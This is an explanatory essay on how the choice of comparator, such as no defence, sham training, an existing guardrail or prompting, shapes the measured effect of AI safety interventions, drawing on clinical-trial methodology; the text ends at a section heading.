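# Choosing the right comparator when testing whether an AI safety intervention works

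## What a comparator is and why it decides the answer

A comparator, or control arm, is the condition that researchers compare an intervention with. In a drug trial it may be a dummy pill, an older drug or no treatment. In a test of a safety measure for artificial intelligence (AI) it may be the model alone, a sham version of the measure, or a safeguard that developers already use. Medical researchers have worked out in detail what a trial can show with each comparator, and drug regulators have written guidelines based on that work. Much of the theory applies to AI models, but some of it doesn't, because models differ from patients in ways that affect how a test should be designed.

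The choice of comparator matters a good deal in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026). The paper tests TRAJSAFE, a small language model that follows a conversation between a user and an AI assistant. Before each reply, TRAJSAFE either does nothing or gives the assistant an instruction, for example to ask about the user's purpose, to keep the answer general, or to refuse. The test used 132 scenarios in which a simulated user pursues a harmful goal over several turns, and an automatic classifier judged whether the assistant produced something harmful. With Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, as the assistant, 86.36% of conversations ended in a harmful completion when there was no defence and 9.85% did with TRAJSAFE, a reduction of 76.51 percentage points.

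The gain over the best existing safeguard is much smaller. GPT-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI classifier that screens the user's messages and alerts the assistant when it flags one, reduced harmful completions to 29.55%. Guo and colleagues describe TRAJSAFE's lead over it as a 19.7% improvement, which is a difference in percentage points (29.55 minus 9.85). The relative reduction is 67%, from 39 harmful conversations with the classifier to 13 with TRAJSAFE. The same TRAJSAFE result can therefore be reported as 76 points better, 20 points better, or two-thirds fewer harmful conversations. The first figure matters to a developer whose model has no protection, and the other two matter to a developer who already runs the classifier.

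The comparator can even determine whether an intervention appears to increase or reduce a side effect. Guo and colleagues also ran 146 harmless conversations on sensitive-looking subjects and counted how often the assistant refused unnecessarily.

| Llama-3.1-8B | No defence | GPT-oss-safeguard | TRAJSAFE | TRAJSAFE against no defence | TRAJSAFE against guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful completions | 86.36% | 29.55% | 9.85% | −76.51 points | −19.70 points |
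| Needless refusals | 8.90% | 55.48% | 11.64% | +2.74 points | −43.84 points |
| Time per turn | 9.6 s | 18.3 s | 12.9 s | +3.3 s | −5.4 s |

An assistant with TRAJSAFE is slower and slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests than one with no defence, but faster and less likely to refuse them than one with the guardrail.

The same data include another comparator, the undefended model given each harmful goal in a single request instead of over several turns. Guo and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 9.85% of these requests, exactly the monitored model's rate in long conversations. By that standard, TRAJSAFE removes the advantage a user gains by splitting up a request but provides no further protection.

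### An effect is a difference

The statistician Paul Holland gave this point a general form. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, argued that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Take a unit *u*, which may be a patient, a field or a machine, and an outcome *Y*. Write *Y*(*u*, *t*) for the outcome if the unit receives the treatment *t*, and *Y*(*u*, *c*) for the outcome if it receives the control condition *c*. The effect of *t* on that unit is then

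*Y*(*u*, *t*) − *Y*(*u*, *c*).

The measured effect depends on the comparator as well as the treatment. In the TRAJSAFE case, the first term of the expression stays at 9.85%, but the effect falls from 76 points to 20 because Guo and colleagues changed the comparator, *c*.

The American drug regulator, the FDA, uses the same definition in its guidance on stating what a trial should estimate. The definition compares the outcome of treatment with "what would have happened to the same subjects under alternative treatment", and the alternative can be no treatment or a different treatment. A claim that a safeguard "reduces harm by 76 points" is therefore incomplete unless it names the alternative.

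### Three interventions

Three kinds of AI safety measure will supply most of the examples from here on.

Alignment fine-tuning is further training that makes a model's behaviour safer or closer to its developers' intentions. It comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a typical recipe in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They first trained each model on example requests with suitable answers, including material that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. They then trained it on preferences between answers, which makes the preferred kind more likely.

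Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, such as one person's private records. Researchers call this data the forget set. Some researchers use "unlearning" more loosely to mean removing a kind of knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, wherever in the training data it came from. Under the strict definition, the ideal comparator is a model retrained without the forget set, but there is no such obvious comparator under the looser one.

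Monitoring leaves the model unchanged and adds a second system that reads the model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activations and flags suspected harm. After a flag, a person may review the exchange, the system may block the reply, or the monitor may steer the assistant towards a safer answer, as TRAJSAFE does.

### Five kinds of control

The standard classification of comparators in medicine comes from a guideline that regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed in 2000, published in America as the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). The European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials* still lists it as the current version. According to the FDA, a control group makes it possible to separate the outcomes caused by the treatment from those caused by something else, such as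 the natural progress of the disease or the expectations of patients and doctors. Of the guideline's five types of control group, four come from the same population as the treated group and go through the trial at the same time, while the fifth comes from outside the trial.

In a placebo-controlled trial, the control group receives something that looks identical to the treatment but lacks the drug. The FDA says this design controls for every influence apart from the drug's own action, including spontaneous recovery and being in a trial, and that this matters more than controlling for patients' expectations alone. This broader purpose is the one that applies to AI. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a model on its own answers to a set of questions, a kind of sham training that keeps the fine-tuning process but removes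 the new content.

A no-treatment control, such as the undefended Llama-3.1-8B, receives no intervention. The FDA worries that patients and investigators in this design know who is getting the treatment, so it recommends the design mainly where blinding is impractical and the outcome is objective. Using an automatic judge that is given only the finished text reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a monitored assistant may write in a recognisable way.

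Dose-response trials compare several amounts of the same treatment. The length of training is a natural counterpart of dose. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless questions and answers, which tends to weaken refusals as a side effect, and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Harmfulness jumped after fine-tuning began, then either rose further or stayed at the higher level. The FDA advises including a zero dose, because equal results at every dose could mean that all doses work or that none does. The original model was the zero dose in this study. Without it, the flat curves among the results would have looked like evidence that fine-tuning does no damage.

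An active control is another treatment that already works, such as GPT-oss-safeguard in the TRAJSAFE study. Researchers may try to show that the new treatment beats the active control or that it is not much worse. To show that it is not much worse, they need a margin fixed in advance and some assurance that the test could have exposed a failure.

External controls, including historical ones, come from outside the study. AI teams commonly use them when they compare their own model's score with one from someone else's paper. The FDA accepts external controls only when the effect is dramatic and the usual course of the disease is highly predictable, and it warns that such trials tend to overestimate the benefit. One reason is that untreated patients from the past usually fare worse than untreated patients in a randomised trial, whose entry criteria exclude many of the sickest. EMA's *Concept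 Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) recommends new guidance on external controls. For language models, the problem lies more in the measurement. Fraser and colleagues point out that benchmark papers have set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, anywhere from 0.01 to 1.0, and that different automatic judges can rate the same text differently. A ten-point gap between two papers may therefore come entirely from differences in how the models were tested.

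### Working at all, and working better

The FDA distinguishes between showing that a treatment has an effect and showing how it compares with another treatment. A placebo-controlled trial measures the absolute size of an effect but gives little information about whether the new drug beats the old one. A trial that shows superiority over an active drug normally also proves that the new drug has some effect, but it leaves the absolute size unknown. A trial with both controls can measure the absolute effect and compare the two drugs. Guo and colleagues' study has both, with an untreated arm in place of the placebo. GPT-oss-safeguard by itself removed 56.81 points of harm in the same test, so TRAJSAFE outperformed an intervention that also reduced harm.

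The FDA notes that beating an active control is evidence of an effect only if the control does no harm. For example, TRAJSAFE makes the assistant refuse harmless requests slightly more often than it would without intervention, but it still beats the guardrail by 43.84 points on this measure because the guardrail increases these refusals far more.

A comparison may also end without a clear winner. The FDA notes that a less effective treatment may still be useful if it is safer. GPT-oss-safeguard has a second mode that also screens the assistant's replies. This mode let through more harm than the first (37.12%) but caused far fewer needless refusals (32.19%). Which mode is "the best existing guardrail" depends on which outcome matters most. Using the second mode as the comparator instead of the first increases TRAJSAFE's lead on harm from 20 points to 27.

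Comparisons with an active control also need more data, because the expected difference is smaller. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives about 60 conversations per arm to distinguish 29.55% from 9.85%, but only a handful to distinguish 86.36% from 9.85%. A small test can therefore show that a safeguard has some effect but have almost no power to show that it improves on current practice.

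### The same model as its own control

Every clinical trial has to work around what Holland named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, which is that nobody can observe both *Y*(*u*, *t*) and *Y*(*u*, *c*) on the same unit. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. Holland describes two ways around this. The statistical way is to give the treatment to some units and the control to others, preferably at random, and estimate the average effect over the population. The other way, common in laboratories, is to assume that two units are identical or that one unit does not change between trials. Someone who flicks a light switch to see whether it controls a lamp is making the second of these assumptions. Holland stresses that such assumptions cannot be tested, even in principle, though careful work may make them plausible.

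A language model is much more like the lamp than the pupil. Its learned parameters, or weights, are stored in a file that researchers can copy exactly. They can fine-tune one copy and leave the other alone, or run the same weights with and without a monitor. Anyone can check byte by byte that the two copies start out identical, whereas Holland's laboratory scientist can only make it plausible that two units are the same. Ordinary conversation does not change the weights, so the order of the tests makes no difference. Every prompt can go to both arms, so researchers do not need to assign prompts at random.

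A before-and-after comparison is worth more for a model than for a patient. The FDA rejects the common description of a patient compared before and after treatment as "his own control", because illnesses improve, worsen and fluctuate without treatment. The comparison therefore depends on an unstated guess about what would have happened without the drug. A stored model doesn't change on its own. If its rate of harmful answers falls after fine-tuning, and the prompts, settings and judge have stayed the same, spontaneous recovery can't explain the fall.

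Chance can still make the two arms differ, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that decisions to refuse flipped between repeated samples at an average rate of 19.4% at a temperature of 1.0, and still 7.8% at a temperature of zero. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. In simulated conversations, the user's second message also depends on the assistant's first reply. The two arms in Guo and colleagues' test share a scenario and a plan, but their wording may differ from the second turn on. More samples per prompt and more conversations per scenario reduce this noise and take few extra resources.

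### What counts as one observation

Because models are easy to copy, researchers can collect tens of thousands of answers from one model and get very narrow error bars, but these can mislead if they count the wrong unit. Prompts are the right unit if the claim is that this particular model became safer. If the claim is that a *method* of training makes models safer, the unit is the training run. Ten thousand prompts put to one trained model then give a sample size of one, just as ten thousand blood-pressure readings from one patient would in a study of patients.

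Training runs also differ by chance, for instance in the order in which a model sees its examples. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the model from one run complied with 73% of unsafe requests and the model from another complied with 82%. If a team had trained once with each of two methods and found a nine-point gap, the seed alone could have caused it.

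The arithmetic is short. Suppose each arm consists of *m* training runs, and each resulting model answers *k* prompts. The variance of the arm's average is then roughly

σ²(runs) / *m* + σ²(prompts) / (*m* × *k*).

Using more prompts shrinks the second term but not the first. A spread of nine points among five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four points between runs. With one run per arm, the difference between two arms has a standard error of about five and a half points, however many prompts the models answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points, researchers would need about ten training runs in each arm. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they come from Fraser and colleagues' most variable case, but many safety papers report only one training run.

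Skipping the repetition can lead to wrong conclusions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for reasoning in Greek rather than of safety, one recipe's accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds, more than it changed with any tested change to the data or recipe. Checking this took one additional training run and invalidated five conclusions already in the draft. Other outcomes, such as the language in which the model reasoned, did not change at all across those seeds. The number of runs a test needs therefore depends on the outcome being measured, and nobody can know it without repeating at least some of the training.

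Starting both arms from copies of one pretrained model can reduce the chance differences between them. Chang and colleagues trained 150 small models from 25 collections of pretraining data and looked at why some failed to refuse more often than others. The choice of data accounted for about half of the variance, the particular pretraining run for about a third, and the seed of the later fine-tuning for about a fifth, all with wide margins of error. Two arms that branch from one pretrained model share its data and its pretraining run, so of these three sources, only the fine-tuning seed can make them differ by chance. However, the result is then established only for that pretrained model, and a claim about models in general requires repeating the comparison with several pretrained models.

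TRAJSAFE is itself a trained model, so its scores may vary with the training seed, which makes some of Guo and colleagues' results more reliable than others. No plausible variation between seeds would eliminate a gap of 76 points. They also tested one feature of their training method, which lets the monitor explore alternative interventions from the same point in a conversation. Harmful completions fell from 20.45% without the feature to 9.85% with it, but Guo and colleagues report only one score for each version, with no spread across repeated runs. This gap of 10.6 points is only a little larger than the one Fraser and colleagues got by changing a seed, though they used a different kind of training.

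The effect also varies with the assistant being protected. TRAJSAFE removed 76.5 points of harm from Llama-3.1-8B, 41.7 from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and 13.6 from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which had much less harm to remove. The average reduction of 44 points does not show this variation.

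## Active comparators and what makes a comparison fair

Doctors usually have to choose between several treatments, and a trial with an active comparator, or active control, helps them do that. Researchers also have an ethical reason to use one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials* that the Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to test a new intervention against the best proven one, if there is one. AI developers face much the same choice as doctors. Many safety problems already have a simple remedy, such as an extra line in the model's instructions, a filter on its answers or some ordinary fine-tuning, and a new method has to improve on that remedy to be worth the extra effort.

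The drawback of an active comparator is that researchers can run it badly. They can easily give too low a dose of a real drug, which can't happen with a placebo. The FDA therefore asks that the conditions of a comparative trial be fair to both treatments. Its guideline describes how the dose, the patients, and the choice and timing of outcomes can make a comparison unfair.

### Dose, population and endpoint

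A drug may look less effective than its rival because the researchers gave too little of it, or harder to tolerate because they gave too much. The FDA says that a convincing claim of superiority sometimes requires testing the control at several doses.

An AI baseline's settings correspond to a drug's dose. They include the learning rate in fine-tuning, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, the threshold of a classifier, and the wording of a prompt. Researchers underdose the baseline when they adjust their own method for months but run the baseline with default settings or a hastily written prompt. They can also overdose it. GPT-oss-safeguard, the classifier in the TRAJSAFE study, looks much harder to tolerate in its first mode, which caused far more needless refusals than its second.

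A trial can favour the new treatment if many of its patients have already failed to respond to the old one. The FDA allows such trials and recommends randomising these patients between the new drug and the old one. This can show that the new drug helps people like them, but not that it is better in general.

The AI counterpart is a test set that the baseline is known to fail. Suppose a company collects attacks that got past its current filter and tries a new filter on them. The old filter scores zero by construction. Chance can produce the whole gap, because models answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Suppose each filter stops 70% of attacks, and which ones it stops varies randomly between runs. Out of 1,000 attacks, the old filter misses 300. The new filter stops about 210 of those 300, and its developers report 70% against 0%. If they ran the old filter again on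 the same 300, it would also stop about 210. Real filters also miss some attacks consistently, so the old filter would usually stop fewer than 210 on the rerun. A fairer test uses attacks that neither filter helped to select.

The FDA's main example of a slanted endpoint concerns drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. These drugs reduce deaths but can cause strokes, so a more powerful one might look better if the trial counts only deaths, but worse if it also counts disabling strokes. The timing of measurements can also slant a comparison. In a trial of painkillers for dental pain, giving extra weight to early measurements favours a faster drug over a longer-lasting one, and giving it to later measurements does the opposite.

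An AI method has an advantage on any metric that its training optimises. If developers reward a model for answers that an automatic judge calls safe, then use the same judge to compare it with a model that wasn't trained against it, part of the gain may come from learning how that judge scores answers. Even with an independent metric, which method ranks higher can depend on the outcome measured. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way of training small changes to a model's internal activations. The method still trailed prompting at making a model bring up a given concept, but when the task was to suppress a concept, it withstood jailbreaks that defeated prompting.

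### How often comparators flatter

The clinical evidence that comparators favour whoever chooses them is strongest where several companies sell competing drugs. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other, 33 of them sponsored by drug companies. The team took the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials, replaced the drugs' names with letters, removed the doses, and asked two physicians which drug each abstract favoured. The physicians didn't know who had paid for the trials. They agreed on the winner every time, and in 27 of the 30 abstracts it was the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid.

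Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for signs of bias. Studies from the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more side effects with no extra benefit. Some of its manufacturer's trials used a range of 2 to 6 mg, while competitors' trials consistently used higher doses, some allowing up to 12 mg. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which excluded the more effective dose of 20 mg. The selection of patients may also have biased the comparisons. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when some of the newer drugs entered trials against it, and researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded people who had already failed to respond to it.

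None of this proves that the doses or the patients produced the 90%, as Heres and colleagues acknowledge. They describe most of the biases they found as subtle, and companies could get a similar figure by publishing only the trials that went well. But there is separate evidence that dose can decide a comparison. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found clozapine, at doses above 400 mg a day, superior to risperidone. Some of the sponsored trials that Heres and colleagues criticised had kept the average dose of clozapine below that level.

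Disputes over dose also arise when no manufacturer runs the trial. In CATIE, a large, publicly funded American trial of antipsychotics, olanzapine did relatively well. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* reports that some critics attributed this to its higher dosing. Patients on olanzapine typically took about 20 mg, which is usually considered equivalent to 160 mg of ziprasidone, but patients on ziprasidone typically took only 113 mg.

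A more basic fault is giving the control group an outdated treatment, and cancer researchers have counted how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues examined 453 late-stage randomised trials of cancer drugs that Chinese ethics boards approved between 2016 and 2021. They called a control suboptimal if the clinical guidelines at the time didn't recommend it or ranked another treatment higher. Sixty trials (13.2%) had a suboptimal control, and these trials enrolled 18,610 people in China. In one trial for HER2-positive breast cancer, the control group received chemotherapy and a placebo, although the guideline preferred drugs that target HER2. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier surveys that found suboptimal controls in the trials behind 17% of American cancer drug approvals from 2013 to 2018, and in 11% of cancer trials in major journals.

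All 12 of the trials with suboptimal controls and published results met their main goal, compared with 78 of the other 93 (84%). With only 12 trials, that difference could easily be chance. But even a genuine success against an outdated treatment is hard for a doctor to use, because it doesn't show whether the new drug beats the current one.

Machine learning has its own version of the outdated control. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that used neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. They applied two rules. The first is to compare speeds at equal accuracy, or accuracy at equal speed, because the same standard solver can run far faster when its user accepts a less accurate answer. The second is to compare against a standard method that is efficient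 for the equation being solved.

Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) that claimed to beat a standard method broke at least one of the rules. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited papers, with stronger baselines. The standard method performed better in seven of them. Lu and colleagues' solver, which had appeared 24 times faster than its baseline, was 10 times slower than the stronger one. Li and colleagues' solver was still faster, but by 7 times instead of 1,000. Papers with fair baselines also tended to report smaller gains.

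McGreivy and Hakim point to researchers' lack of expertise in numerical methods, the many choices that go into a paper, and rewards for positive results as causes, and they don't single out commercial sponsors. They also checked 60 papers on a different neural method, which its users know is slower than standard solvers. Only 5 of the 60 abstracts mentioned relative speed, compared with 61 of the 76 from papers that claimed a win.

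The 79% and the 13% aren't directly comparable, because the 79% covers only papers that claimed a win and counts comparisons at unequal accuracy, which have no equivalent in the cancer survey. Still, some of the gap may arise because cancer specialists publish guidelines that rank treatments, so an ethics board can look up whether a control is out of date. The researchers who studied fluid equations had to find out for themselves which of many numerical methods was fastest for their problem. AI safety is probably closer to the fluid equations case, since few of its problems have an agreed ranking of standard remedies.

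### The dispute over steering

A recent argument about sparse autoencoders involves nearly all of these faults. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns, without labelled data, to rebuild a model's internal activations from a large dictionary of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Another language model then typically looks at the texts that activate each feature and gives the feature a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Steering means influencing what a model writes by changing its activations while it runs. To steer the model towards a concept, researchers amplify the matching feature. They hoped this would give them a way to control models that people could inspect, unlike ordinary fine-tuning.

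Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared SAEs with other ways of making a model bring up a concept. They used two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and 500 concepts for each layer they tested. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it was relevant to the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

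score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. On average over both models, prompting scored 0.894 and SAEs scored 0.165. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, scored 0.615. LoReFT, a related method that learns a small edit to the activations, scored 0.741.

Wu and colleagues took some care to be fair to SAEs. They drew the concepts from the SAEs' own list of labels, and for each concept they chose the best of 14 steering strengths, using five instructions to choose and another five to evaluate. The other methods had training examples, so Wu and colleagues also tried using those examples to pick a better SAE feature for each concept, but this scored slightly lower (0.157). One important weakness, which they acknowledged, is that many of the automatic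 labels were shallow or missed the more abstract concepts. Steering with a wrongly labeled feature amplifies something other than the intended concept, a problem that prompting avoids by asking for the concept in words.

They may also have used the data poorly when picking features. They chose the feature that best *detected* a concept in text, but a good detector may have little influence on what the model writes. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features only by such statistical scores gives suboptimal steering across several methods and tasks.

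Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, made a similar diagnosis and proposed a filter. They amplified each feature once, measured how much this raised the probability of the words most closely associated with it, and discarded the features that had little effect. Scores roughly doubled in their first test, but that test defined success as those same words appearing in the steered text, which is almost exactly what the filter selected for. Their second test used AxBench's three ratings, which are more independent of the filter.

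| Gemma-2-9B | Tested by | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Wu and colleagues | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, strictest filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement, which is right if the comparator is AxBench's published SAE score. The filter raised scores over their own unfiltered SAEs by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the total gain over AxBench came before they applied any filter. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge might explain this earlier gain, and they did use a different judge model. They copied the LoRA and prompting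 scores from AxBench without rerunning those methods, so the scores don't include whatever boost the new set-up gave to SAEs. The filter also removed the concepts whose features steered badly, while the LoRA average still included those concepts.

In the fullest reply, *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with labels from people. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features whose activity matched a tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. Then they steered Gemma-2-9B with those features and scored the answers with AxBench's method. In their charts, the average scores for several forums are level with the LoRA reference, at about 0.6, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 for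 SAEs in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher than steering with these features.

Part of this improvement looks real. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their procedure on one layer and seven forums, and it also worked on a layer they had kept out of the tuning. They also compared features selected by their procedure with features picked at random, while keeping the old automatic labels. The selected features steered better, so easier labels can't account for the whole gain.

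### Did the reply treat both sides equally?

LoRA and the SAEs were not tested under the same conditions, and most of the differences favoured the SAEs. LoRA was never run on the Stack Exchange concepts. Its score comes from AxBench's concepts, with AxBench's messy labels and at different layers of the model. Jørgensen and Hansen did rerun prompting, and it also scored clearly higher on the new concepts, which they suggest is because the simpler labels were easier for the model to understand. LoRA might well have improved for the same reason, and then the SAEs would no longer be level with it.

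The two methods also faced different tasks. LoRA had to learn whichever concept the benchmark specified, while the SAEs only had to steer towards concepts for which the procedure had already found a well-matched feature. This is like testing a drug on patients chosen because they are likely to respond. It's a sensible way to find out whether SAEs contain *some* features that steer well, but a developer who needs to control one particular behaviour would want to know how often a suitable feature exists.

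The two methods also received unequal supervision. AxBench's LoRA trained on 72 positive examples per concept, while the SAE procedure could search large collections of posts that people had already tagged. The SAE procedure also chose from a much bigger dictionary of features than AxBench had used. The amounts of data are hard to compare directly because searching for a feature and training an adapter use data differently, but a fair test would at least have given LoRA the same tagged posts.

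To tune steering, Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for each feature and generated 20 responses at each strength. They present this as an improvement on AxBench, which they say used a single strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues, in the AxBench paper, describe choosing the strength separately for every concept. The difference is in the amount of data, because four-way cross-validation leaves 15 responses for choosing a strength, compared with five in AxBench.

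The LoRA reference may have been weak. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, tried LoRA at four learning rates and scored 0.914 on AxBench with Gemma-2-2B. AxBench's own LoRA had scored 0.637 and 0.641 on that model. If the rest of the set-up was comparable, the original LoRA was poorly tuned, and a better-tuned one would also have beaten prompting, which scored 0.698 and 0.731. That would overturn part of AxBench's original ranking and leave SAEs well behind fine-tuning again. LoRA was also easier to match than LoReFT, another fine-tuning method, which had scored 0.777 and 0.764 on the larger model.

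Jørgensen and Hansen argue that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models specifically to follow instructions. Whether it is unfair depends on the claim being tested. A developer deciding how to control a model has no reason to rule out prompting, the cheapest tool, just because models are trained to respond to it. But if a researcher wants to know whether SAE features influence the output, the features don't need to beat prompting, and a random feature would be a better comparator.

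The reply shows that AxBench's score of 0.165 understated what well-chosen SAE features can do, at least in Gemma. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well. It is still unclear whether SAEs match fine-tuning under equal conditions, because nobody in this exchange ran both methods on the same concepts with the same data and similar tuning effort.

### A test of fairness

Readers can check most comparisons of safety methods with five questions.

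A fair comparison tunes both methods equally. The simplest way to check this is to count the settings that the researchers tried for each method, on data separate from the final test. For a prompt, the settings are different wordings. Some methods need more tuning than others. According to *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026), each SAE feature needs its own steering strength, which researchers currently find by trying many values. That search is part of the work the method requires, and a fair test would allow a similar search for the baseline.

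Unequal tuning does less damage to a comparison when it favours the method that loses. AxBench tried 14 strengths for each SAE feature and only one generated prompt for each concept, and prompting still won easily. Researchers can also deliberately bias a test against their own method. Gröger and colleagues compared their trained steering vectors with vectors extracted from a model without training. For the extracted vectors, they used whichever of six variants did best on the test questions, which is normally cheating. The trained vectors still won, by 0.68 to 0.17.

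Both sides of a comparison should have access to the same data. If a new monitor was trained on 1,000 labelled conversations, the baseline should be able to use them too, either for training or as examples in its prompt. Otherwise the gain may come from the data, and a developer could get it more easily by giving the same data to the old system.

A fair comparison gives both sides the same compute, for training as well as for running the system. McGreivy and Hakim note that speed comparisons for neural solvers usually leave out the compute used to generate data and train the network. For monitors, the compute used at run time also matters, because they may add seconds to every reply. A demanding comparator for TRAJSAFE would use the same extra time in a simpler way, for instance by having the assistant check its own draft.

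A fair comparison gives the safeguard and the baseline the same information about the test. Developers often design a safeguard with particular attacks in mind, then compare it with a general-purpose baseline whose prompt doesn't mention those attacks. Adding a description of them to the baseline's prompt is easy. If the safeguard then no longer outperforms the baseline, its advantage came from that information.

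*Did the researchers compare the methods at the same loss of usefulness?* This question applies McGreivy and Hakim's first rule to safety. Almost any safeguard can reduce harm by refusing more requests, so a lower rate of harm means little if the rate of needless refusals is higher. One mode of GPT-oss-safeguard allows less harm than the other but needlessly refuses more requests. TRAJSAFE did better than both modes on both measures, so its lead doesn't depend on how many needless refusals a developer will accept. When the results are mixed, researchers can adjust each safeguard until it refuses the same share of harmless requests, say 5%, and compare the harm that remains.

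AxBench accounts for this trade-off by including usefulness in its score. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a model steered towards "China" answered a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The answer got full marks for the concept but zero for following the instruction, so its overall score was zero. A single score is convenient, but it weighs control against usefulness in the same way for everyone. A developer with different priorities needs to see the separate ratings at each steering strength.

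## Alignment fine-tuning: inert controls and the untreated model

Comparing a new method with an established one shows which works better, but not why either works. Doctors use placebos to find that out, because the placebo group shares everything with the treated group, including patients' expectations and the natural course of the disease, except the drug's own action.

Expectations matter little in fine-tuning, but the other reasons for using an inert control still apply. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 harmful requests, each paired with a polite refusal, and the model then gives fewer harmful answers. The refusals may be the reason, but the training also changed the model's weights, made it more likely to give short answers in one format, and perhaps damaged skills it needs to give a harmful answer at all. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these effects.

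A sham arm separates them. Let *H*₀ be the original model's rate of harmful answers, *H*ₛ the rate after sham training, and *H*ₜ the rate after the real safety training. Then

*H*₀ − *H*ₜ = (*H*₀ − *H*ₛ) + (*H*ₛ − *H*ₜ).

The left side is the total reduction. On the right, *H*₀ − *H*ₛ is the effect of being trained at all, and *H*ₛ − *H*ₜ is the effect of the safety content. A developer deciding whether to release the new model cares mostly about the total. A researcher who claims that a particular kind of data makes models safer has to show that *H*ₛ − *H*ₜ is above zero.

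### Building a sham

Researchers can make a sham dataset in several ways, each of which removes something different. They can keep the prompts and replace the answers with neutral ones, shuffle the answers among the prompts, use the model's own answers, or choose answers at random.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) ran several of these shams side by side in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, a study of programming ability rather than safety. They trained a copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to write better code. They then gave this copy, the teacher, thousands of prompts unrelated to code, each asking it to choose between two ordinary words such as "tie" and "jacket". A fresh copy of the original model, the student, learned from 5,664 of these one-word answers, and its programming improved. Each control student saw the same prompts with different answers.

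| Answers the student learned from | Score on a programming test |
|---|---|
| The teacher's choices | 51.22% |
| The teacher's words, moved to other prompts of similar difficulty | 45.88% |
| The teacher's choices, shuffled across all prompts | 46.19% |
| The original model's own choices | 46.65% |
| Random choices (one training run; the others had four) | 45.12% |

The four sham controls scored within about 1.5 points of each other and roughly five points below the real treatment. The strictest sham used the same words the same number of times, and the 95% interval for its difference from the real treatment is 1.2 to 9.6 points. Practice with the format and the teacher's preference for certain words can't explain the gain, because the control students had both.

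In the experiment, a student that started from the same weights as its teacher picked up some of the teacher's training from harmless-looking answers. If a team asks its safety-trained model to write the "neutral" answers for a sham, those answers may therefore carry part of the treatment into the control arm. It would be safer to have the original model or a person write them.

### Same prompts, better answers

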